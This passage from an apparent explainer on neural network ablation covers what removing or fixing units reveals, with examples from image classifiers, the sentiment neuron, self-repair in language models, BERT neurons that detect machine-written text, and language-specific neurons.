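| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 55.4 points | 2.1% |

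Removing four units, less than 1% of the layer, eliminates more than half of the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing 20 units eliminates almost nine tenths of it. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 preserves almost nine tenths of that ability.

The removal test shows that the 20 units are necessary, but not whether they are sufficient without hundreds of others. The keep-only test shows that they are nearly sufficient within this layer, but it could also succeed if the layer held so many copies of the information that any 20 units would be enough. That is roughly what happened with the BERT neurons that detect machine-written text. The ski-resort units pass both tests, so they must carry most of the information about ski resorts that this layer passes to the rest of the network.

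The keep-only test is stricter in VGG-16 than it would be in a language model, because each layer of VGG-16 receives input only from the layer before it. No information about the image can bypass the 512 units. In most language models, information can flow around a layer, so Shilov and colleagues had to check separately that their layers mattered at all.

The paper describes no comparison with removing 20 randomly chosen units, but the keep-only test also partly makes up for this. A random set of 20 would contain fewer than one of the top 20 on average, and the rest would come from the 492 units whose joint removal lowers accuracy by only 3.7 points. It would be surprising if removing a random set lowered accuracy by anything close to 27.9 points.

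The ski-resort results are typical. Bau and colleagues repeated both tests for all 365 classes, choosing the top 20 units separately for each class. On average, removing the top 20 lowered two-way accuracy to 53.0%, and keeping only the top 20 lowered it by 3.6%.

### Damage that an average can hide

When the 20 units are removed, accuracy over all scenes falls by only 0.7 points, and Bau and his co-authors write that it "is hardly affected". With 36,500 validation images, 0.7 points is about 256 images. If false alarms were negligible, ski resorts account for about 56 of these, which leaves a net loss of about 200 in the other 364 classes. That could mean about half an image lost per class, or 50 images lost in each of four classes. Since the network gets only about 53 images right in an average class, it would then get almost none right in those four. The losses could be larger still if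 other classes improved.

Other snowy scenes in the dataset, such as ski slopes, snowfields, glaciers and snowy mountains, probably rely on some of the same units, since a unit that responds to snow should help with all of them. Some sharing is unavoidable because picking 20 units for each of 365 classes means making 7,300 picks from only 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a recognisable object tend to be important for many classes, while units important for one class or none are harder to interpret. This suggests that many classes share the snow unit, and that the "ski-resort units" are a combination whose members can also serve other classes.

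Two-way accuracy also hides confusion between similar classes, because it averages false alarms over 364 classes, most of which look nothing like a ski resort. Suppose the network with only 20 units accepted as many real ski resorts as before but also accepted every image from 27 other classes. Its false-alarm rate would rise by 7.4 points and its two-way accuracy would fall by 3.7 points, the same fall that the team measured. So although the 20 units are enough to tell a ski resort from a kitchen, the published score doesn't show that they are enough to tell one from a snowfield.

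Checking whether everything else stayed the same requires the accuracy of each similar class before and after the removal, and the largest fall in any class. With 100 images per class, that largest fall will be around 6 points by chance if the removal changes 2% of images from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Hits and false alarms for the target class should appear separately. The wrong answers that replaced the right ones are also useful, since a ski resort relabelled as a snowfield suggests a more specific loss than one relabelled as a ballroom. The same figures for several random groups of 20 units would show how much of the change to expect from removing any 20 units.

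Researchers can choose the similar classes before measuring the damage by checking how strongly each class activates the units. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing face-selective units in an image network hurt recognition most in the categories that activated those units most. The correlation between activation and change in recognition was −0.61, or −0.54 when only the most selective 1% of units in each layer were silenced. The first correlation accounts for a little over a third of the variation between categories, so ranking classes by activation only suggests which to test first.

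### The same units on other images

Bau and colleagues ablated the ski-resort units only on validation images from the same scene collection as the training images. They did test the responses of an airplane unit on ImageNet, whose images and classes do not overlap with that collection. The unit came from a network trained without airplane labels. A simple cut-off on its peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a two-way classification accuracy of 85.6%. The unit's selectivity therefore carried over to new photographs, but the team did not ablate it on ImageNet.

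Adversarial images are a more extreme case, in which an algorithm makes tiny changes, invisible to a person, that cause a classifier to fail. The team changed a ski-resort photograph so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas, although the picture contained no beds, heads or sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had ranked as most important for the original class and the false one. This suggests that the ranking still identifies the relevant units on adversarial images. However, the team only measured activity on these images and did not restore the snow unit's original values to see whether the network would classify the photograph correctly again.

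### Groups chosen by what they respond to

The ski-resort units did well on the removal test partly because the team had chosen them by how much damage removing each one caused. Groups chosen by activity give less uniform results. Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of churches, and picked the 20 units whose activity best matched the trees. Removing them reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3%, while the buildings stayed intact and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help draw trees. Forcing 20 door units to high values added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or sky. Activating the door units was therefore enough to produce a door only in some places, depending on the rest of the network.

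In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) tested groups of neurons in a model that turns sound clips into features for classifiers. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and was trained to predict hidden parts of recordings, without class labels. They calculated how often each neuron was active on each class and selected those active mostly on a few classes. For music, they used a collection of 1,000 clips in ten genres. Classical music and jazz shared 26 of the selected neurons, more than other pairs of genres did.

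Setting these 26 neurons to zero improved accuracy on country and pop. Kawamura and colleagues don't mention any loss on classical or jazz, which the intact model had classified perfectly. Removing 26 random neurons changed nothing. The team suggests that the model had relied too much on the shared neurons, and that removing them corrected earlier mistakes. For instance, the neurons may have led the model to classify some quiet country songs as jazz.

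This result shows that the neurons affect classification, but not that the model depends on them to recognize classical music or jazz. The margins on classical and jazz clips may still have shrunk. There are only about 100 clips per genre, so each clip changes a genre's accuracy by at least one percentage point, and a small gain could come from one or two clips. The control may also be weak, because the team selected the neurons partly for being active often. Random neurons that are active equally often would make a fairer comparison.

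The same method gave the expected pattern on recordings of actors expressing emotions. Anger and happiness shared 22 neurons, and removing them lowered accuracy on both emotions but changed it only slightly on the others. Removing random neurons caused smaller changes, scattered across the classes. Anger and happiness are both high-energy emotions, so the shared neurons may respond to an excited voice. That could help identify either emotion, just as snow helps identify several kinds of scene.

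### Removing part of a neuron's range

Zeroing a shared neuron removes whatever it contributes to every class. A narrower ablation would remove only the activations that go with the target class. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose such a method, called NeuronLens. They observed that a neuron's activations on one class tend to form a bell curve, and that the curves for different classes are often centred on different values. For each neuron they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations on the target class, then apply this rule to every input:

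new activation = 0 if the activation lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ; otherwise unchanged

For example, suppose a neuron averages 4 on sports stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The rule sets the neuron to zero whenever its value is between 3 and 5. If its values on sports stories are normally distributed, this range covers about 99% of them. If its value on a business story is 7, the rule leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary zero ablation would set it to zero.

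The team selected large groups of neurons, taking 50% of one late layer in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. These were the neurons with the highest average activation on the target class, ignoring sign. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on news stories in four categories and encyclopedia articles in 14 categories.

| Model and texts | Target drop, whole neurons | Off-target drop, whole neurons | Target drop, range only | Off-target drop, range only |
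|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

The range method damages the target class nearly as much and the other classes less. The result is fairly selective in GPT-2, but in Llama the other classes still lose half to two thirds of their accuracy. One likely reason is that the curves overlap more in Llama. On the encyclopedia articles, 67% of the measured overlaps between pairs of classes were below a quarter in GPT-2, compared with 27% in Llama. Llama's accuracy also starts at 100%, because the team kept only texts that the model had classified correctly, so any change of answer counts as damage.

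Varying the width of the range supports the idea behind the method. In one test on GPT-2, removing activations within 2.4 standard deviations of the mean left accuracy at 61.3% on the target class and 93.1% on the others. Widening the range to 4.5 standard deviations reduced accuracy only to 59.7% on the target class but to 88.0% on the others, so the extra activations it removed mattered mainly to the other classes.

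There are also exceptions to these averages. For science and technology news in GPT-2, removing whole neurons lowered accuracy by 94.0 points on the target class and 2.4 points on the other three classes. The range method did worse on both, lowering accuracy by 88.7 points on the target class and 8.0 points on the others. It also lowered the model's average probability for the right answer on the other classes by 51 points, compared with 4 points for removing whole neurons, although the model still got most of those answers right.

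*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, casts doubt on how general the advantage is. It compared the two ablations in Gemma-2-2B, another language model, scoring each by the target drop minus the off-target drop. On news, the range method scored 8.1 points and whole-neuron ablation scored 9.6. The two methods were within half a point of each other on emotions, encyclopedia articles and named entities, and the range method was clearly ahead only on parts of speech, by 15.1 to 11.5. The range method's consistent benefit was that it did less damage to general language ability. In the news experiment, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went up by 1.0 with ranges and 16.9 with whole neurons.

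The range rule is based only on the target class's activations, regardless of whether other classes have the same values. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also tried reducing each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target class. Compared with the range method, this raised the difference on news to 34.7 points but lowered it on encyclopedia articles from 16.8 to 11.3. Taking other classes into account can make an ablation much more selective, but it doesn't do so reliably.

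Range-limited ablation can also miss a neuron's activations on out-of-distribution data, because their range may shift. Haider and his co-authors estimated each range and measured the damage on the same collection of texts. If sports stories from another source raised the example neuron's activation to 6 instead of 4, the rule would not ablate it, and the target drop would shrink even if the network still depended on the neuron. Ablating the whole neuron on the new texts too would help distinguish a shifted range from a lost dependence.

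## The sentiment neuron and other detectors a model can do without

Removing twenty units from an image classifier nearly eliminated its ability to recognise ski resorts. By contrast, a classifier that uses a text model's activations to predict whether a review is favourable works about equally well without the sentiment neuron, the best-known neuron in a text model, even though that neuron alone predicts this almost as well as the whole network does.

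Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. The network processes text from left to right, and after each byte it updates 4,096 units, whose values hold everything it retains about the text so far. The training used no labels for whether a review was favourable or unfavourable.

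The team then ran labelled reviews through the network and recorded the units' values after the last character. They trained a logistic regression on those values, a simple classifier that multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. On IMDB film reviews, one unit's values formed two clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones, and a single cut-off on that unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

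They also fixed the unit's value while the model was generating text. The reviews were favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1, though some of the unfavourable ones contained a favourable sentence. The evidence is a set of random samples, but it suggests that the unit affects the model's output as well as being a good predictor of sentiment.

The 4,096 values also worked on other collections. They gave 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, beating the previous record of 90.2%. On Yelp reviews of businesses they reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that only counts short sequences of words. Training on many more labelled Yelp reviews hardly helped. The team attributes this to the model having learned little about hospitality or location from product reviews.

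### Taking the neuron away from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the network that Radford's team had released. They trained a new logistic regression on 4,095 of the network's 4,096 values, leaving out the sentiment neuron, and measured its accuracy on a held-out fifth of the reviews. They also trained a classifier on the sentiment neuron alone.

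| Collection | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.11 points, or about two test sentences, on SST. Using that neuron alone gave accuracy within a point of using all the neurons on IMDB, but about three points lower on the other datasets.

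Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these did better than the sentiment neuron did by itself. A random draw of 100 units from 4,096 includes the sentiment neuron about 2.4% of the time, so nearly all the classifiers worked without it. This is strong evidence against the conclusion that one unit holds almost all the information about sentiment.

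Donnelly and Roegiest's result is weaker evidence about whether the network depends on the neuron. Retraining allowed the classifier to shift weight onto other units, and a classifier with fixed weights might have lost much more accuracy. The other 4,095 values also came from runs in which the sentiment neuron was working. Because units feed one another at every step, some of them may have received their information about sentiment from that neuron. A true ablation would hold the neuron at a constant value from the first character to the last, then read the other units. It could also measure whether the model got worse at predicting text. Donnelly and Roegiest did neither, so their result is compatible with the finding that overwriting the neuron changes what the model writes.

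In their other experiment, they tested the classifiers on unusual input by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. Accuracy with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. On IMDB, where the reviews are about ten times longer, adding one word hardly mattered, but adding ten words reduced accuracy to 50.30%. The problem comes mostly from reading the units only after the last character. When the classifier used each unit's average over the whole text, it still got 89.13% of the altered SST sentences right. The experiment doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but that neuron probably contributed to the drop, because its value follows the sentiment of the passage the network is currently reading.

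### Two neurons with the same signal

A neuron can predict a class perfectly without being necessary if another neuron carries the same signal, as in the toy circuit that needs only A or B. Suppose neurons A and B both output +1 on a favourable review and −1 on an unfavourable one, and a classifier answers "favourable" if their sum is above zero. Half the reviews are favourable and half are unfavourable, so mean ablation sets a neuron to 0. Ablating either neuron alone therefore leaves every answer unchanged.

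| Neurons removed | Total on a favourable review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| A | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% |

Removing one neuron halves the total, which acts as a margin here, but doesn't change accuracy. If the next layer capped the total at 1, the margin wouldn't reveal the redundancy either, and only removing both neurons would show that the classifier depends on the pair.

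The way a classifier learns its weights can create this kind of redundancy. Many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. Giving A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0 results in a penalty of 4, while giving each a weight of 1 produces the same total with a penalty of only 2. The penalty therefore favours spreading the weight over every copy of the signal. An L1 penalty, which uses the sum of the absolute weights, is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favour spreading the weight. So two classifiers that use the same network's activations can perform equally well but differ in how much they depend on one neuron.

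*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) connects the problem to the philosophy of causation. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, philosophers call this overdetermination. If a second person would throw only if the first missed, they call it preemption. In both cases, the window would still break without the first stone. Neurons A and B are an example of overdetermination, or standing redundancy, because both always carry the signal and neither changes when the other is removed. Self-repair resembles preemption because a later part of the network changes what it does when an earlier part is missing.

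Researchers can distinguish a standing copy from a backup that changes in response to the ablation by holding the suspected backup at the value it had in the intact run. Performance stays high if the backup is a standing copy, because that value is enough, and falls if the backup had to change to compensate.

### Repair during the run

Self-repair is easy to measure in transformer language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logit, or score, of every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a layer directly adds to the logit of the highest-scoring word, then ablate the layer and measure how much that logit falls. It should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose one of their inputs.

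McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, often found the opposite. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They applied resample ablation to entire attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. In the examples they examined closely, after they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the model's preferred word. They called this the Hydra effect. Some late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the preferred word's logit, also lowered it less.

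At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The removed layer's direct contribution best predicted the response at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so self-repair can develop without it.

A whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the smaller components that make up an attention layer, from models of several families and tested them on ordinary text. They measured

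self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. On some words it exceeded the head's contribution, so the logit rose after the ablation.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after ablation, the simplest case, in which no later layer responds, gives

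change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. But rescaling multiplies the logits of all words by the same factor, which cannot change their order, so this part of the repair doesn't correct any answers. The effect of rescaling also depends on the ablation method. For one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most, rescaling raised the logits in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation.

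*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a case like removing both A and B. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ablating all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for them. Ablating the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the team ablated the three heads and held the backups their method had identified at their original values, the margin fell sharply, so the backups had been compensating by changing.

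To find the backups, they measured how much damage removing each head did in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then ranked heads by the increase. This ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They also proved that methods using only the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from a useless component, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient-based estimate of influence and zero effect when ablated alone.

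The line between standing redundancy and self-repair is less clear than the two stone-throwers suggest. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that many apparent backups are already at work in the intact model, where they push against the right answer. Because such a component responds linearly, its contribution to the answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the removed neuron no longer distinguishes the classes. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 after the ablation. Nothing has switched on. The component was opposing a signal, and its opposition shrank along with the signal. Of 81 neurons and similar components that the ablation could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The experiments cover mainly one task, judging statements true or false, so other kinds of self-repair may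 well work differently.

Parts of a model also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they subtracted a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer partly restored it, most strongly early in the network. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has the name-completing backups but its neighbouring layers don't show this pattern.

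### What a null result rules out

If ablating a neuron leaves performance unchanged, the network doesn't depend on that neuron alone for those inputs, within the precision of the test and for the chosen replacement value. Someone who wants to save computation can therefore delete the neuron, but deleting it won't remove the ability the test measures.

A neuron may contribute to an answer in normal runs even if removing it doesn't change that answer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important parts of a model may be better protected against removal. Before calling a neuron irrelevant, a researcher can check whether removing it shrank the margin, then remove it together with likely substitutes. This search can be long because a model may contain several non-overlapping groups of neurons that each change the same answer.

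A neuron that is unnecessary on the reference data can still be necessary on out-of-distribution data, because its backup may not work there. Suppose neuron A responds to praise and neuron B responds to star ratings written in the text. Removing A has no effect on reviews that contain both, because B still detects the sentiment, but it could ruin the classifier's accuracy on reviews without star ratings.

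### Units that linear classifiers pick

Researchers often look for important neurons by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a network's activations, as Radford's team did. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) cite the sentiment neuron as a warning about this practice and test the practice on four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

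For each class, they divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity and overall activity. They measured selectivity as a unit's average activation on the class minus its average on other classes. They trained a probe on each group to see how well its units predicted the class. Separately, they set all the units in the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. Unlike accuracy, this score changes when the correct class falls from, for example, second place to fortieth.

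Probes worked best on units that were either much more or much less active for the target class than for others. Yet zeroing the less active units had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. One likely reason is that a unit that is less active for juncos (a kind of bird) is already close to zero on pictures of them, so zeroing it there changes little. A probe can still use that low activity to recognize juncos. If the network uses it too, zeroing the unit should make the network mistake other things for juncos, but Hayne and colleagues scored only pictures of the target class.

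Removing most of the groups that favoured the class also did little damage. The most damage came from removing units that were both highly selective and highly active. In AlexNet, removing one such group lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places on pictures of bookcases, while no group lowered it by more than 60 on pictures of juncos. Removing the most selective and active group also did the most damage in the other three networks, though several other groups mattered too in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Activity may matter partly because zero ablation changes a unit more the higher its usual activation is. Repeating the test with mean ablation would show how much of the effect remains.

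### Neurons that mark machine-written text

The earlier example of BERT neurons whose removal hardly mattered comes from *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (September 2026). Nobody had trained BERT to recognise machine-written text, and the team left its weights unchanged. They recorded 768 activations in each of its 12 layers at a marker that opens every text, for a total of 9,216 neurons.

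The machine-written texts came from six language models (the generators), and the team treated each generator separately, using 3,750 of its texts and 3,750 human ones. To choose neurons, they trained a probe with an L1 penalty strong enough to reduce all but 53 to 92 of the 9,216 weights to zero. The choice was fairly stable across 15 repetitions with different splits of the data, with 45 to 62 neurons per generator chosen at least 12 times. The team then mean-ablated the chosen neurons in the input to a second probe, which they had trained on all 9,216 neurons and did not retrain.

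| Generator | Accuracy before ablation | Drop, chosen neurons | Drop, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 0.11 points | 0.00 points |
| MPT-30B | 97.2% | 0.05 points | 0.00 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 0.10 points | 0.00 points |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 98.6% | 0.11 points | 0.02 points |
| Cohere-Command | 90.5% | 1.06 points | 0.06 points |

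Each test used 1,500 texts, so the drops for the first five generators amount to fewer than two texts each. The drop was larger for Cohere-Command, a model from the company Cohere, at about 16 texts, compared with about one for random neurons. This drop had a standard deviation of 0.52 points across repetitions, but it grew steadily as the team removed more of the chosen neurons.

The team interprets this to mean that BERT's information about Cohere's texts is partly concentrated in the chosen neurons. The effect could also come partly from texts near the probe's dividing line, where a small change can flip the answer. The probe was least accurate on Cohere's texts, so more of them probably lay near that line. Ablating random neurons also lowered accuracy most on these texts. Either way, the dependence is slight, since the probe lost only 1.06 of the 40.5 points by which it beat the 50% expected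 from guessing.

The ablation tests the added probe, which is not part of BERT. The team stored the activations once, edited the stored numbers and gave them to the probe, without running BERT again. No later layer could respond to the missing neurons, so self-repair cannot explain the small drops. The drops come from redundancy already present in the stored values, which the probe's penalty on squared weights encourages it to use. If the team had changed a neuron in BERT's third layer and rerun the model, the activations in the next nine layers would have changed too, and the damage could have been larger or smaller.

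Copying in activations from other texts had a clearer effect than using averages. Giving human texts the chosen neurons' values from machine-written texts on similar subjects changed the probe's answer to "machine" for 1.07% to 8.15% of the human texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times as often as with random neurons. In one case, replacing 62 values raised the probe's estimated probability that a human news article was machine-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. A value from a machine-written text supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which an average does not.

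To test unfamiliar sources, the team sorted 11 generators into five families. They chose neurons using four families, trained a probe on those neurons alone, and tested it on the fifth. With 91 to 125 neurons, accuracy ranged from 76.3% on the Cohere family to 93.7% on the LLaMA family. A probe using all 9,216 neurons, also trained without the fifth family, scored 88.6% and 99.7% on those two families. The team reports that the small sets kept 86% to 94% of the full probe's accuracy. That comparison favors the small sets because guessing is already 50% accurate if half the texts are human, as in the main experiment. The small sets kept about 68% to 88% of the full probe's accuracy above guessing.

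The chosen neurons therefore carry information that is useful for generators outside the search. But the team compared them with the full set of neurons, not with random groups of the same size, and random groups of 100 did surprisingly well at predicting sentiment. The team also removed no neurons when testing on new families, so we don't know whether a probe would depend on these neurons any more for those families than it did for five of the six original generators.

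## Neurons for one language

A classifier did not need the sentiment neuron, even though that neuron predicted its class well. In small language models, by contrast, removing a neuron that responds to a single language can make the model noticeably worse at predicting text in that language. In larger models, removing one neuron makes little difference, so researchers remove groups of neurons, which often makes the model worse at other languages too.

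Most of these studies measure performance by prediction loss. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.

loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The same change looks larger in perplexity than in loss. If the loss rises by 8%, from 3.00 to 3.24, perplexity rises by 27%, from 20.1 to 25.5.

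### One neuron for French and one for German

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. They ran proceedings of the European Parliament through the models and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. Then they trained classifiers to tell from a single neuron whether a passage was in French.

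They set the French neuron to zero on every token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, and the loss on other text hardly changed. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The rise in loss on French text is more informative than the small effect on other text, since zeroing a neuron changes little where its activation is already close to zero. The neuron also responds to French names in text that isn't French, so it is not a pure French detector. Gurnee and his co-authors suggest that such neurons help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. A similar neuron for Go is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

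Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked more closely at a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. They also found it with one-neuron classifiers, and it distinguished German from English almost perfectly. They ablated it by fixing it at its average value on English text, which raised the loss on German text by over 10%. Because that value is close to the neuron's usual value on English, the ablation could hardly have harmed English. Measuring the loss on Dutch text would have been a harder test of whether the damage is specific to German.

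To find out which tokens the neuron affects, the team measured its direct and indirect effects separately. They first ablated the neuron while holding all later layers at their values from the intact run, which leaves only its direct effect on the output. Then they kept the neuron intact but gave the later layers their values from the ablated run, which isolates the indirect effect. The direct effect raises the scores of common German tokens and barely changes those of common English ones. The indirect effect comes through later neurons that complete common German three-token sequences only when the German neuron is active.

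On 189 of these sequences, ablation more than doubled the loss. The team chose these sequences partly because the neuron mattered for them, so the figure describes the strongest cases, not German in general. They also placed the sequences after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most common in German. This jumbled text is very different from parliamentary speeches, so the test is close to an out-of-distribution one. However, the team used it to select sequences, so it shows that the effect can survive in odd contexts but not how often. Otherwise, they measured the loss on European Parliament text, which was part of Pythia's training data. A German recipe or text message would be a better test of transfer.

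The study also shows that a neuron can be selective for German without the model depending on it. At some point in training, 229 neurons were good at distinguishing German from English, but removing most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. The important German neuron was already accurate at the 13th saved copy of the model, yet ablating it raised the German loss by only 0.4% at the 20th copy, compared with over 10% at the 100th. The model had learned to predict the 189 sequences before it came to depend on the neuron for them, so a model can learn them without relying on the neuron, even though the finished model needs it.

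### Groups chosen by activation entropy

The most widely used method for finding groups of language neurons comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They call it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, and it works as follows:

1. Run text in each language through the model and record the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation is above zero. Tang and his co-authors used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
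2. Divide each neuron's shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the result for language k q_k.
3. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ q_k ln q_k, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are rarely active in any language. Assign each neuron to every language in which its original share exceeds a threshold.

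For example, suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. The normalised shares are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.51. A neuron equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. A neuron active on 0.6%, 0.05% and 0.05% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.51, so the method needs a threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

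Tang and colleagues set the chosen neurons to zero in several models, including LLaMA-2. On Wikipedia text, removing one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language, though for a few pairs, such as Chinese and Japanese, it also raised it in the other language. The Wikipedia text was newer than the models' training data, but it came from the same source as the text used to find the neurons.

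They also asked the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 open-ended questions, which GPT-4 had translated into six languages, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model scored between 2.86 and 4.30, depending on the language. The table shows how many points it lost.

| Neurons removed | Fall in that language | Average fall in the other five | Largest fall in another language |
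|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.62 (French) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1.09 (Chinese) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.02 (Spanish) |

Removing random neurons lowered no language by more than 0.17 points, so the drops in the target languages depend on which neurons were removed. But in three of the six cases, another language lost more points than the target. Some of this spillover makes sense because French and Spanish are closely related, and Chinese and Japanese share many characters and about a quarter of their language neurons. Vietnamese isn't related to Spanish, though both use the Latin alphabet.

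Answering questions tests whether the effect transfers, because it is a different task from continuing an encyclopedia article. Performance in the target language still dropped, but the damage was less selective than on Wikipedia. It's hard to say whether the new text or the new metric caused the difference, since GPT-4's scores and perplexity measure different things.

### Controlling the output language

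In an early experiment, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) tested whether language neurons can make a model write in a particular language, in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*. They ranked neurons by how well their activations separated one language from five others, and took the 1,000 at each end of the ranking. They then fixed each of these neurons at its median value for the target language, rather than removing it. When XGLM, a small multilingual model, wrote text without a prompt, the share in the target language rose from 9.3% to 88.3%, averaged over the six languages. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, it rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%.

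Kojima and colleagues also activated the neurons during translation, using a prompt that didn't name the target language. Activating German neurons in LLaMA-2 raised the share of German answers from 0% to 66% on a dataset that had also supplied sentences for finding the neurons. The effect was somewhat weaker on two new datasets, where the share rose from 0% to 48% and from 2% to 53%. When the prompt asked for German, activating another language's neurons almost never changed the output to that language. These results are evidence that the neurons can be sufficient to set the output language when nothing else determines it, but they don't show that the model needs them.

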